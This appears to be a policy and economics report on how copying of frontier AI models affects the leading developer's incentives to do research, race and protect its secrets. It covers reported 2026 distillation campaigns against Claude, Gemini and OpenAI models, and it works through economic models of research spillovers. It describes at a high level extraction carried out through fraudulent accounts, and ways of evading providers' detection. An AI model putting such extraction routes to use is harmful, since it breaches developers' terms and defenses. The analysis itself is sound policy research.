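# How a leading AI developer's incentives change when it knows it is being copied

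## What it means for a leading AI developer to know it is being copied

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and others follow some months behind. In this report, the leader is the company with the most capable models, and a follower is a rival behind it that copies some of its work. Copying means any transfer of the leader's results to a follower without the leader's consent, legal or not. A follower can train on the answers of the leader's model, obtain the model itself, or learn how the leader built it. Followers also achieve some of their results through their own research.

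A leading developer that learns it is being copied can respond in roughly four ways. It can spend less on research, because a rival will share the proceeds. It can race harder, so that whatever the follower copies is soon out of date. It can rely more on secrets that are harder to take. Or it can seek help from the government. A company can do several of these at once. What it knows about copying also affects its willingness to pause, meaning to halt work on stronger capabilities while continuing safety work.

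### What a follower can take

The most common form of copying is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes authorized distillation from the adversarial kind. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, gives a small example of distillation, drawn from a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, a model made by the American company OpenAI. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train a model from the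 Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because a team can keep the answer to one expensive query and use it repeatedly.

A follower that distills a leader's model gets better at the tasks it asked about, but it does not get the leader's training data or methods, or everything the model can do. AsiaOne also reported that it still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

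A follower that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run the model without having to train it first. It can also retrain the model for its own purposes. But it still needs enough computing power to serve customers, and it lacks the know-how that produced the weights, so it cannot easily make the next version. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the company's analysts saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-linked hacking groups they track. It adds that a rival who can query a model as a customer may not need to break in.

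People carry research secrets in their heads and in documents. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls a 2024 case in which American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking the company's AI secrets and passing them to two firms in China. A training method can be worth more than a finished model because the follower can apply it to models that the leader has not built yet. But the follower needs chips to apply the method and to find the adjustments that make it work on different data and hardware.

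Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes this point about chips in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. The paper argues that better algorithms multiply computing power rather than replace it. It cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The argument suits Anthropic's long-standing support for American limits on chip sales to China. But the paper also reports that executives at leading Chinese developers name scarce computing power as a main constraint on their progress.

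### One theft and continuous copying

The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's capability at one moment. The lead is the time since the leader had the capability the follower has now. In a hypothetical example, the leader is at 60 on an open-ended capability scale and gains 2 points a month, while the follower is at 48. The capability gap is 12 points, and the lead is six months because the leader passed 48 six months ago.

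Catch-up time is how long the leader could halt before the follower drew level. It can't be calculated from the gap or the lead alone, because it also depends on how fast the follower moves once the leader stops. A follower that gains 1 point a month needs a year to close the 12-point gap, while one that gains 2 needs six months. Part of that speed comes from the follower's own research, which is the progress it would make with nothing to copy. How large that part is for real followers is disputed.

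If the follower steals the leader's weights once, and its own research yields 1 point a month, it jumps to 60 on the day of the theft. A year later, the leader is at 84 and the follower at 72, so the lead is back to six months. After two years, the leader is at 108 and the follower at 84, and the lead has grown to twelve months, because the theft gave the follower only the weights the leader had that day.

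Compare a follower that never steals the weights but copies continuously and stays six months behind. It stands at 72 after one year, level with the thief, and at 96 after two years, well ahead of it. The thief gets more at the start and the steady copier gets more in the end, though the steady copier never passes the leader by copying alone. (The sums leave out one thing in the thief's favor. A strong model can help with research, so stolen weights might raise that 1 point a month.)

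Real copying is less continuous than this, but Anthropic caught one campaign that came close. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company found the Chinese developer MiniMax extracting Claude's outputs for a model that MiniMax had not yet released. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If copying follows this pattern, the follower can start learning from every improvement the leader sells the next day, although turning the outputs into a finished model takes longer.

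Suppose the leader spent $100 million on the research behind its last 12 points and would earn $300 million from it if nobody copied. The follower trains on the leader's outputs and sells a cheaper product, so the leader earns $200 million instead. Economists call the results the follower got without paying a spillover. They call the share of the value that the leader keeps, here two thirds, the appropriability of its research. The project is still profitable, but it would lose money if the leader could keep only $80 million.

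### Why the leader's belief matters

Copying reduces a leader's revenue even if the leader doesn't know it is being copied. An unaware leader sees a cheaper rival close behind and reacts much as it would to a rival with excellent researchers. It will not hide its methods or ask for protection against copying until it believes it is being copied.

A follower six months behind the leader may be a strong research laboratory or a diligent copier, and the gap is the same either way. Anthropic complained in its account of the distillation campaigns that people who cannot see the extraction take the followers' quick advances as proof of independent innovation. A leader that makes the same mistake will misjudge what the rival could do without copying.

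The leader must also expect followers to copy its future models, because today's research spending pays off in models it has yet to release. One past theft is weak evidence of this if the leader has since fixed the weakness that allowed it, while a rival that switches to copying a new model overnight is much stronger evidence.

A leading developer can also fail to notice copying. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April 2026 that leading American companies watch for misuse of their models with "mixed success", and that they hold back from stricter checks because these make the product harder for everyone else to use. Copying through third parties is even harder to detect. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) singles out the purchase of other people's conversations with a model as a route that remains hard to catch even where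 companies can stop direct extraction. A company therefore probably undercounts how much it is being copied. It could equally make the opposite error and credit copying with more of a rival's progress than it explains, and a company that has found thousands of fraudulent accounts may be prone to this.

### What leaders knew by late 2026

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about being copied shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). About a year later, on 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the US House committee on competition with China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on what OpenAI and other American laboratories had developed. OpenAI also told the committee that it had detected new methods designed to get around its defenses.

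Google published its own findings the same day. The Google Threat Intelligence Group described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, whose breadth suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the campaign as it happened and protected the model's internal reasoning. The group attributed such attempts to companies and researchers all over the world, though nearly all the public argument since then has been about China.

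Anthropic gave the most detailed account, on 23 February. It reported three campaigns, by DeepSeek, MiniMax and a third Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Together they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms and its ban on commercial use from China.

| Follower | Exchanges with Claude | What the campaign targeted | What tied it to the company |
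|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning; grading of answers; politically safe replies to sensitive questions | request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use in agents; coding; computer use; vision | request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents; tool use | request data and infrastructure; timing that fitted its public product plans |

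Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms in some cases. Outsiders cannot inspect the logs, but Anthropic had much more than a suspicion. It watched MiniMax's copying from data collection through to the launch of the finished model. MiniMax accounts for roughly four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 1%, although DeepSeek dominates the public debate. These totals are a poor guide to how much each company gained, because a small number of well-chosen exchanges may teach a model more than a large number of routine ones.

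Other accusations followed. In written testimony to the House committee that April, Mahmood also listed xAI, the maker of the Grok models, among the accusers. In May Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months", though it called such estimates uncertain. It thought the lead could reach 12 to 24 months if the government blocked both distillation and illicit access to chips.

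On 8 September 2026, three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published a joint advisory on how Chinese developers distill American models. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They also said that Moonshot AI had moved from copying one American model to copying another, using data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2 and then data from the much newer Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

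Parts of the advisory deserve caution. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period, and months after R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they offer no cost estimate of their own. It also notes that the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is an inference, and that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

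China's foreign ministry answered the next day. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation (*China slams US allegations on AI distillation*, China Daily, 2026). Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, pointed out that the ministry had not addressed the charges against any particular company, and that none of the six was known to have rebutted them by 10 September. In talks with American officials that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They also said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. At the end of September, OpenAI alleged wide-scale distillation by Moonshot AI (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of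 distilling models*, 2026).

By late 2026, the leaders had good evidence that followers were copying them repeatedly and on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much the copying helped them. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Settling the question would require an estimate of how fast the followers would progress with nothing to copy, which can't be drawn from a count of accounts and exchanges.

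## How copying lowers the return on research

According to the classic economic argument, a leader that expects followers to copy its next model will spend too little on the research behind it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that private firms underinvest in research partly because they can't keep the resulting knowledge to themselves.

### Why firms underinvest in knowledge

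Arrow treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Information is expensive to discover but cheap to reproduce, so a single buyer can pass it on and destroy the seller's monopoly. Buyers also can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. A firm can avoid these problems by using the information only in its own products, but Arrow pointed out that any productive use reveals at least part of it, and that employees take it with them when they change jobs. This problem is unusually direct for an AI developer, because every answer it sells could also be used to train another model.

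Arrow thought that the law could only partly solve the problem. If elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat, everyone who uses it for that purpose should pay the discoverer. So should a rival who is prompted by the result to test chemically related metals, and anyone who profits from what the rival finds. No workable patent system could track everyone who owed payment. Arrow therefore expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are mostly used in other people's research.

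The leader in the earlier example kept two thirds of the value of its research and still made a profit. But if a project costs $100 million and would earn only $140 million without copying, two thirds is about $93 million, so the leader drops it. Copying therefore stops the least profitable projects first, while very profitable ones still go ahead.

Arrow compared the research firms do with the amount that would be best for society. Firms would do less than that even if nobody copied them, because research is risky and, Arrow thought, firms tend to avoid risks they can't pass on. A company can therefore spend enormous sums on research and still underinvest in Arrow's sense. Arrow also saw a benefit in copying, because once knowledge exists, it is most efficient to let everyone use it for free.

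### A model of two firms that learn from each other

Arrow's argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) provides the standard model for working out the size. In the model, two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do, then how much to produce. If the firms together produce Q units, the price is a − bQ, so it falls as they sell more.

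Research lowers the cost of making each unit. Without any research the cost is A. If firm i does an amount of research x_i and its rival does x_j, firm i's unit cost is

A − x_i − βx_j

where β is the share of the rival's research that reaches firm i without payment. At β = 0 nothing leaks, and at β = 1 everything does. The research itself costs γx²/2, so each additional unit is more expensive than the last. For an AI developer, x could stand for a drop in the cost of delivering a given capability. It could equally stand for better quality, because an improvement that makes every buyer willing to pay a dollar more has the same effect on profit in this model as a dollar off the unit cost.

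To solve the model, start with the second stage. Given both firms' research, firm i will produce

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

The most important term here is (2 − β). When a firm's own unit cost falls by 1, its output rises by 2/(3b). When its rival's unit cost falls by 1, the rival expands and the firm's output falls by 1/(3b). A unit of research lowers the firm's own unit cost by 1 and its rival's by β, so the firm's output rises by (2 − β)/(3b). The firm keeps its full cost saving, but its output rises by less because the leak also strengthens its rival.

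Back in the first stage, each firm earns bq_i² from its sales and subtracts the cost of its research. If both choose the amount that maximizes their own profit, each does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

With b = 1, γ = 2 and a − A = 100, each firm does 28.6 units of research when nothing leaks, 22.2 when half leaks and 14.3 when everything does. A full leak in both directions halves research, but the firms no longer duplicate each other's work. Each firm uses the other's 14.3 units of research as well as its own, so its unit cost still falls by 28.6 and customers pay the same price as when nothing leaks.

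D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also asked what happens if the firms choose their research jointly but still compete for customers. With the same numbers and a full leak, each firm would do 40 units of research, compared with 14.3 when they choose separately. With no leak, each would do 12.5 instead of 28.6. The two approaches produce equal amounts of research at β = 0.5. Above that, a firm acting alone does less than the pair would choose together because it ignores the benefit to its rival. Research is at least as valuable when the leak is high, but, as Arrow argued, the firm that pays for it collects too little of the value.

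### When only the follower copies

In that model both firms learn from each other, but a leader whose follower copies it learns less in return, and perhaps nothing. Amir and Wooders studied one-way leaks in *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles, and Research Joint Ventures* (2000). Their firms start out identical, then one becomes the innovator and the other the imitator. In a companion paper, *Effects of One‐Way Spillovers on Market Shares, Industry Price, Welfare* (1999), they found that with such leaks the standard model has only lopsided outcomes, with market shares and profits that depend on how much leaks and what research costs.

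The following example borrows the idea of a one-way leak and puts it into d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas, with the leader and follower fixed in advance. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real company. The leader's unit cost is now A − x_L, and the follower's is A − x_F − βx_L. Their outputs become

q_L = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_L − x_F] / 3b

q_F = [(a − A) + 2x_F + (2β − 1)x_L] / 3b

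At any given level of sales, the leader's gain from another unit of research is proportional to (2 − β), while the follower's is proportional to 2, since none of its own research leaks. Each firm does research until the gain from one more unit equals its cost. With γ = 2, that gives x_L = (2 − β)q_L/3 and x_F = 2q_F/3. Solving for both firms together, with b = 1 and a − A = 100 as before, gives these results:

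| Share of the leader's research that leaks (β) | Leader's research | Follower's research | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 60.0 | 533 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 21.4 | 64.3 | 408 | 2,296 |

A full leak cuts the leader's research by three quarters, from 28.6 to 7.1. The factor (2 − β) halves from 2 to 1, and the leader's output also halves, so any saving applies to fewer units. In the two-way case, the leader's output stayed at 42.9, so its research fell only by half. A leader that learns nothing from its rival therefore has much more reason to cut research than one that can copy in return.

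The follower's research rises from 28.6 to 42.9 because the leader's results lower the follower's costs, so it sells more and each further saving applies to more units. Oddly, at a full leak the follower's unit cost has fallen by 50 and the leader's by only 7.1, which puts the copier far ahead. This happens because, in the example, the follower is as good at research as the leader, which leaves out most of what makes it a follower.

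If the follower instead can't do any research of its own, the leader does 40 units of research when nothing leaks and 12.5 when everything does. That is still a fall of more than two thirds, but the follower only catches up with the leader rather than overtaking it. Only the fall in the leader's research occurs under both assumptions, so only that result deserves any weight.

Even that cut comes from an example that leaves out time. The firms do research once and sell once, and the follower has the leader's results on the first day of sales. A real leader sells its new model for a while before a copy arrives, and may earn most of its profit in that time. It also uses what it learned to build the next model, so some of the return on today's research comes later. Both effects would make the cut smaller. The example also leaves out the possibility that a leader does more research to stay ahead.

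### Does the risk of theft limit training budgets?

Writers on AI safety forums have applied the same reasoning to stolen models. Ladish and Heim (2022) warned in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that hackers would target companies developing advanced AI. A commenter asked whether the prospect of theft was reducing what companies would spend on a large model. The commenter suggested that this might help explain why nobody was paying for billion-dollar training runs, and why companies preferred research that relied on engineering skill and was harder to steal.

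In *Hot Take*, software engineer Peter Jordan argued that if anyone could steal any model, nobody would make a profit from training one, and advanced AI would arrive only if some rich group paid for it as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, the incentive to invest and race would be huge, so better security at AI companies might speed up the race. But Jordan noticed that the argument seemed to predict less investment than there was. Governments could almost certainly steal models from the top companies already, yet investors had just given OpenAI $40 billion to pursue its stated aim of building artificial general intelligence.

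Part of the answer is that Jordan's limiting case requires many copiers. In the example above, the leader still does some research when everything leaks because it shares the market with only one rival. If the same model has nine followers who copy everything, a unit of research raises the leader's output by 1/11 of a unit, compared with 1/3 when there is one follower. With enough copiers, the gain nearly disappears. But as Jordan acknowledged, most people can't steal a frontier model, and those who can still need the computing power to run it.

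One participant in a later forum debate argued that companies will build powerful models for commercial reasons, and that the possibility of theft does little to deter them. Timing is part of the explanation, because a model can repay its cost before a copy reduces its earnings. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and would earn $100 million a month, after running costs, for 18 months. A copy would halve those monthly earnings from the day the copy goes on sale.

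- If the copy arrives after six months, the leader earns $1.2 billion and makes a profit.
- If it arrives after two months, the leader earns $1 billion and breaks even.
- If it arrives on the first day, the leader earns $900 million and loses money.

A possible copy also lowers the expected return less than a certain one. If the leader thinks there is a 30% chance of a copy on the first day, and otherwise none, it expects to earn $1.53 billion. On these numbers, the chance would have to reach about 89% before the project stopped being worthwhile on average. But a leader that has watched a follower switch to each new model within a day can't treat copying as unlikely. It should put the chance near 100% and estimate how long the follower will take to turn the new model's outputs into a product, and how good that product will be.

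A reply to the 2022 comment argued instead that companies could insure against theft fairly cheaply. It pointed out that film studios and software companies put hundreds of millions of dollars into files that are easy to copy. The comparison shows that easy copying and large budgets can coexist, but insurance works for rare losses. An insurer that expected followers to copy every model would charge at least as much as the developer would lose from the copying. Arrow noted, in discussing insurance, that people insured against fire take less trouble to prevent it. A fully insured developer would likewise have less reason to guard its weights.

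The risk of theft hasn't stopped investment in AI. TechTarget's *AI model theft* puts the combined 2025 commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to AI infrastructure and development at more than $300 billion, up 46% on the year before. That is strong evidence against the idea that current security makes large AI projects unprofitable, but weak evidence about whether the companies would have spent even more with better protection. The total also includes a lot of infrastructure, such as data centers, which a follower can't copy by querying a model.

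Distillation is more likely than theft to reduce a leading developer's research budget, because it recurs with each release and leaders now expect it. A single theft is uncertain, comes at an unpredictable time and gives the thief only one model. How much distillation reduces research budgets depends on how well and how quickly the copies compete.

### When the effect is strong or weak

A copy hurts the leader only if it takes sales or forces prices down. Because Anthropic doesn't allow commercial use of Claude from China, a copy that a Chinese company sells only to customers there costs Anthropic little revenue. In the model, the follower's gain would then no longer lower the leader's output, so the leader's incentive to do research would not depend on β. If the same company offers its copy cheaply worldwide, it competes with Anthropic again.

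The damage from copying also depends on the kind of product the leader sells. In a 1990 correction to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expected more research to leak when products are standardized, because a rival can then more easily build the results into its own. Developers who buy answers by the token can often switch to a cheaper model with little trouble. A company that has built its internal systems around one supplier's tools, and relies on that supplier's security and support, is slower to switch. Copying should therefore do more damage to a leader that mainly sells raw access to a model.

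They also expected general research to leak more than work on a specific application, which fits Arrow's view that basic research suffers most. In AI, however, distillation mainly lowers the return on finished capabilities, because it doesn't reveal the leader's methods. The leader loses more if a general insight about training leaks, but it may be able to keep that insight secret for longer. Which kind of research a leader cuts first will depend on what its followers can copy.

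Copying lowers the return on research most when followers quickly produce close substitutes, sell them to the leader's customers, and offer the leader nothing worth copying in return. The effect is weak when a new model earns back its cost in a few months or when customers have reasons to stay with the leader.

Arrow's paper also gives a reason to doubt that a threatened leader will simply spend less on research. Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor who sells to a competitive industry, because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it was already earning. Copying reduces the profit on the leader's current model, so the leader has less to lose by replacing it.

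## How copying can make the leader race harder

A leader deciding how much to spend on research compares the profit it would make by investing with the profit it would make by not investing while its rivals catch up. Copying lowers both. If it lowers the profit from not investing by more, the leader has more to gain from investing than before, so it races harder.

### What the leader loses by standing still

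Suppose staying ahead for the next 24 months would cost a leader $5 billion more than standing still. If it stands still, its lead runs out in the number of months it was ahead. (A real leader might stay ahead longer, because a follower that depends on copying slows down when there is nothing new to copy.) Now suppose copying gets easier, and the lead falls from 12 months to 4.

Whether the leader invests depends on what a lead is worth. In case A, customers pay for the best model however small its advantage, so the leader earns $300 million a month with any lead. In case B, they pay according to the size of the advantage, so the leader earns $25 million a month for each month of its lead. If the leader in case B stops investing, its lead and income both shrink steadily to zero.

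| Case | Lead | Profit from staying ahead, before the $5 billion cost | Profit from standing still | Gain from staying ahead | Does the leader invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 months | $7.2 billion | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion | No |
| A | 4 months | $7.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $6.0 billion | Yes |
| B | 12 months | $7.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $5.4 billion | Yes |
| B | 4 months | $2.4 billion | $0.2 billion | $2.2 billion | No |

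In case A, a leader that keeps investing earns as much with a short lead as with a long one. But a leader that stops has only 4 months of profit left instead of 12, so investing becomes the better choice. In case B, the shorter lead also removes most of what the leader would earn by staying ahead, so the $5 billion is no longer worth spending. With these numbers, the leader invests in case A if its lead is shorter than about 7 months, and in case B only if its lead is longer than about 11 months.

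Case A also assumes that a closer rival doesn't force the leader to cut its prices. With a 4-month lead, the $5 billion buys 20 extra months of profit, so it pays only if the leader still earns more than $250 million a month. If competition from the copies cuts that profit to $200 million a month, the leader gives up in case A too.

A leading AI developer probably has some customers who need the best model and some who don't. A bank that wants to find flaws in its software before attackers do may pay for the best model available, while a company that uses AI to sort customer emails may be happy with an older, cheaper one. Copying is more likely to speed up a developer that earns most of its money from customers like the bank.

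### Competing on price or on quantity

Mookherjee and Ray (1991), in *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations*, modeled a leader with a list of possible innovations, each of which costs a fixed amount and lowers its unit cost. The follower can't innovate, but its unit cost gradually falls toward the leader's as it copies. Mookherjee and Ray found that how the follower's progress affects the leader's gain from its next innovation depends on how the two firms compete.

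Let the leader's unit cost be c and the follower's be r, and let the price be a − bQ, as in the previous section. If the firms sell identical products and compete on price, the leader charges just under r and takes the whole market. Its profit is

(a − r)(r − c) / b

If they compete on quantity, each decides how much to produce and both sell something. The leader's profit is then

(a − 2c + r)² / 9b

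The table below applies these formulas to an innovation that lowers the leader's unit cost from 40 to 30, with a = 100 and b = 1. The follower's unit cost is 60 if it has copied little and 50 if it has copied more.

| How the firms compete | Follower's unit cost | Leader's profit if it stands still | Leader's profit if it innovates | Gain from innovating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On price | 60 | 800 | 1,200 | 400 |
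| On price | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| On quantity | 60 | 711 | 1,111 | 400 |
| On quantity | 50 | 544 | 900 | 356 |

The stronger follower lowers the leader's profit in every case. Under price competition, it lowers that profit by 300 if the leader doesn't innovate, but by only 200 if it does. This is because the leader has to cut its price to 50, so it sells 50 units instead of 40, and the innovation saves it money on each unit. Under quantity competition, the stronger follower takes customers away, so the saving applies to fewer units. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's firms also compete on quantity, which is partly why copying only ever reduced the leader's research in the previous section's example.

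In the table, the follower's unit cost is the same whether or not the leader innovates. In the full model, the follower copies the innovation too, and Mookherjee and Ray found that faster copying then has two opposing effects on when a leader competing on price innovates. The leader innovates once the follower's cost has fallen to some threshold. Faster copying gets the follower to any given threshold sooner. But it also lowers the threshold, because an innovation that the follower will soon copy is worth less to the leader, so the leader waits for the follower's cost to fall further. If copying is very slow, the follower's cost takes so long to fall that the next innovation is far off. If copying is very fast, the leader also waits a very long time, or never innovates. Between these extremes, there is a range in which faster copying brings the next innovation forward.

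Even then, faster copying never increases the total number of innovations that the leader adopts. Under quantity competition, the leader starts by adopting every innovation worth adopting, and faster copying can only reduce how many are worth adopting.

The innovations in this model already exist, and the leader only chooses when to adopt them. The result may therefore apply more to when an AI developer releases a model than to how much research it does. The result also depends on the products being identical. A referee pointed out to Mookherjee and Ray that if the two firms' products differ somewhat, a stronger follower can reduce the gain from innovating under price competition as well. A developer that must secure chips and data centers long before it sells any answers is arguably closer to competing on quantity than on price.

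### Research is most intense when rivals are level

A better-known result is that a little copying speeds up a whole industry. It comes from *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000; final version 2001). In their model, two firms share each industry, technology advances in steps, and a follower has to draw level before it can take the lead. A firm that spends more on research can expect to make its next step sooner, and each firm chooses how much to spend according to how much better off the step would leave it. The follower also has some chance of catching up for free, and this chance, h, measures the ease of imitation.

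In the simplest version, a firm that is one step ahead does no research, because the authors don't allow a longer lead. Leaving out interest, the research effort x of each firm when the two are level solves

x²/2 + hx = G

where G is the immediate gain in profit from moving ahead, divided by a measure of research costs. Easier copying lowers x because a firm that moves ahead expects to lose its lead sooner. A similar equation gives the follower's effort. The frontier of the industry advances only when a firm moves ahead from a level position, so the average number of advances a year is 2x times the share of time that the firms are level.

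The following figures come from these equations, with G set at 0.5 and the corresponding gain from catching up at 0.2. They are only an illustration.

| Ease of imitation (h) | Research by each firm when level (x) | Share of time the firms are level | Advances per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 22% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 40% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 82% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 99% | 0.10 |

A little copying raises the rate of progress from 0.43 to 0.49 advances a year, but a lot almost stops progress. The same pattern appears in most versions of the full model, which allows longer leads. The exceptions are cases where competition is already close to its maximum and even a little copying can slow growth.

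In the table, level firms do less research every time copying gets easier. Progress speeds up at first only because the firms spend more of their time level, when both are trying to pull ahead, so the speedup isn't evidence that a leader responds to copying by racing harder. In the full model, a leader also does less research at any given lead when copying is easier, but it works harder when it loses the lead. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found something similar in a two-stage patent race, where both firms do more research if the follower catches up. In these models, a developer that is being copied but is still six months ahead therefore has no reason to speed up yet.

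Aghion and colleagues also tried two AI-relevant changes to the model. In one, a follower finds it harder to catch up the further behind it is. Leaders then do more research, because each advance also makes them harder to catch. Distillation may weaken this motive, since a follower can send questions to the leader's newest AI model however far behind it is. But the follower still has to use the answers to build a good model of its own, which may well be harder when it is far behind.

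In the other case, a follower can learn only from technology that the leader has put to use. A leader may then complete an innovation but not use it, so that nobody can copy it. In the calculations, no firm did this with an innovation that put it only one step ahead, but firms with longer leads sometimes did. Such a leader would look slower to its customers than it was.

The best-known evidence on real companies comes from Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*. They matched the patents of 311 British firms in 17 industries to the firms' accounts for 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to about the typical industry's level and then fell, forming an upside-down U. Because successful innovation can itself change the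 level of competition, they also examined increases in competition caused by privatizations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, and found the same pattern.

This is good evidence that stronger competition can push innovation either way, but only indirect evidence about copying. Thin margins can come from many competitors, low trade barriers or falling demand as easily as from imitation. In the paper's model, the curve falls because intense competition leaves followers with little to gain from catching up, so they stop trying. That explanation doesn't fit a follower that can catch up cheaply by copying. The fall doesn't come from discouraged leaders either. A firm one step ahead does no research at any level of competition in the model, because whenever the leader advances, the follower automatically learns the leader's old technology.

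Aghion and colleagues also compared industries by how close their firms were in productivity. Where firms were closer, there was more innovation at any given level of competition, and the curve relating innovation to competition was steeper. If copying brings AI developers closer together, this finding is the strongest support for the idea that they will race harder. But the British firms may have been close for reasons other than copying, and firms that caught up through their own research may expect to keep more of the benefit from their next discovery than firms that are being copied.

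### When each firm waits for the other

Copying can also lead firms to wait for someone else to pay for the next step. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied two firms competing to develop an innovation that might also benefit the firm that didn't develop it. They found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

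The reason is that Katz and Shapiro let the second firm adopt the new technology for free as soon as the first has invested, as Femminis and Martini (2007) explain in *Spillovers, disclosure lags, and incentives to innovate*. Dasgupta (1988) took a similar approach in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*. The second firm can then do better than the first.

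Suppose a new capability costs $2 billion to develop and would earn each of two developers $2.5 billion once both have it. If the second developer can copy it immediately for free, the first makes a profit of $0.5 billion and the second makes $2.5 billion. Each would develop the capability if it knew the other never would, but each has a reason to wait for the other to go first. Now suppose that copying takes a while, and that the first developer earns an extra $3 billion in the meantime. Going first then yields $3.5 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for copying, so both hurry to be first. They have a reason to race rather than wait once the head start is worth more than the $2 billion development cost.

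Femminis and Martini studied cases between free copying and no copying. In their model, the cost of an innovation falls over time, and the second firm can reduce its cost further by learning from the first, but only after a delay. When an innovation is large and there is nothing to learn from a rival, firms rush to be first. If there is enough to learn, the second firm follows as soon as the delay is over, so the first has less time alone in the market and less reason to rush. Both firms still innovate, but the first does so later. Copying can therefore slow a race even when it is far from easy enough to make every firm wait.

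The delay has often been long in other industries. Femminis and Martini cite survey estimates of about two years in Japan and more than three in the United States for new production processes that firms had not patented. The delay may be much shorter in AI, given how quickly MiniMax switched to copying a new Claude model.

A leader has reason to wait only if another developer might innovate first. In Mookherjee and Ray's model, the leader never waits for its follower to innovate, because the follower can only copy. Similarly, an American developer has little reason to wait for a Chinese follower that lacks the chips to overtake it. It might wait for another American developer that could pay for the next expensive advance, if it could learn enough from the result. Even knowing that an approach works would save it some failed experiments. But well-funded developers within a few months of one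 another also have the most to gain from a head start, so they seem more likely to race than to wait for one another.

### The hydrogen bomb decisions of 1950

In early 1950, the United States learned that a spy had given the Soviet Union some of its most important nuclear secrets. President Truman made two decisions about the hydrogen bomb around then, on 31 January and 10 March. The timing raises the question of whether learning about the copying made the United States race harder, though a government that fears for its security has more at stake than a company that fears for its profits.

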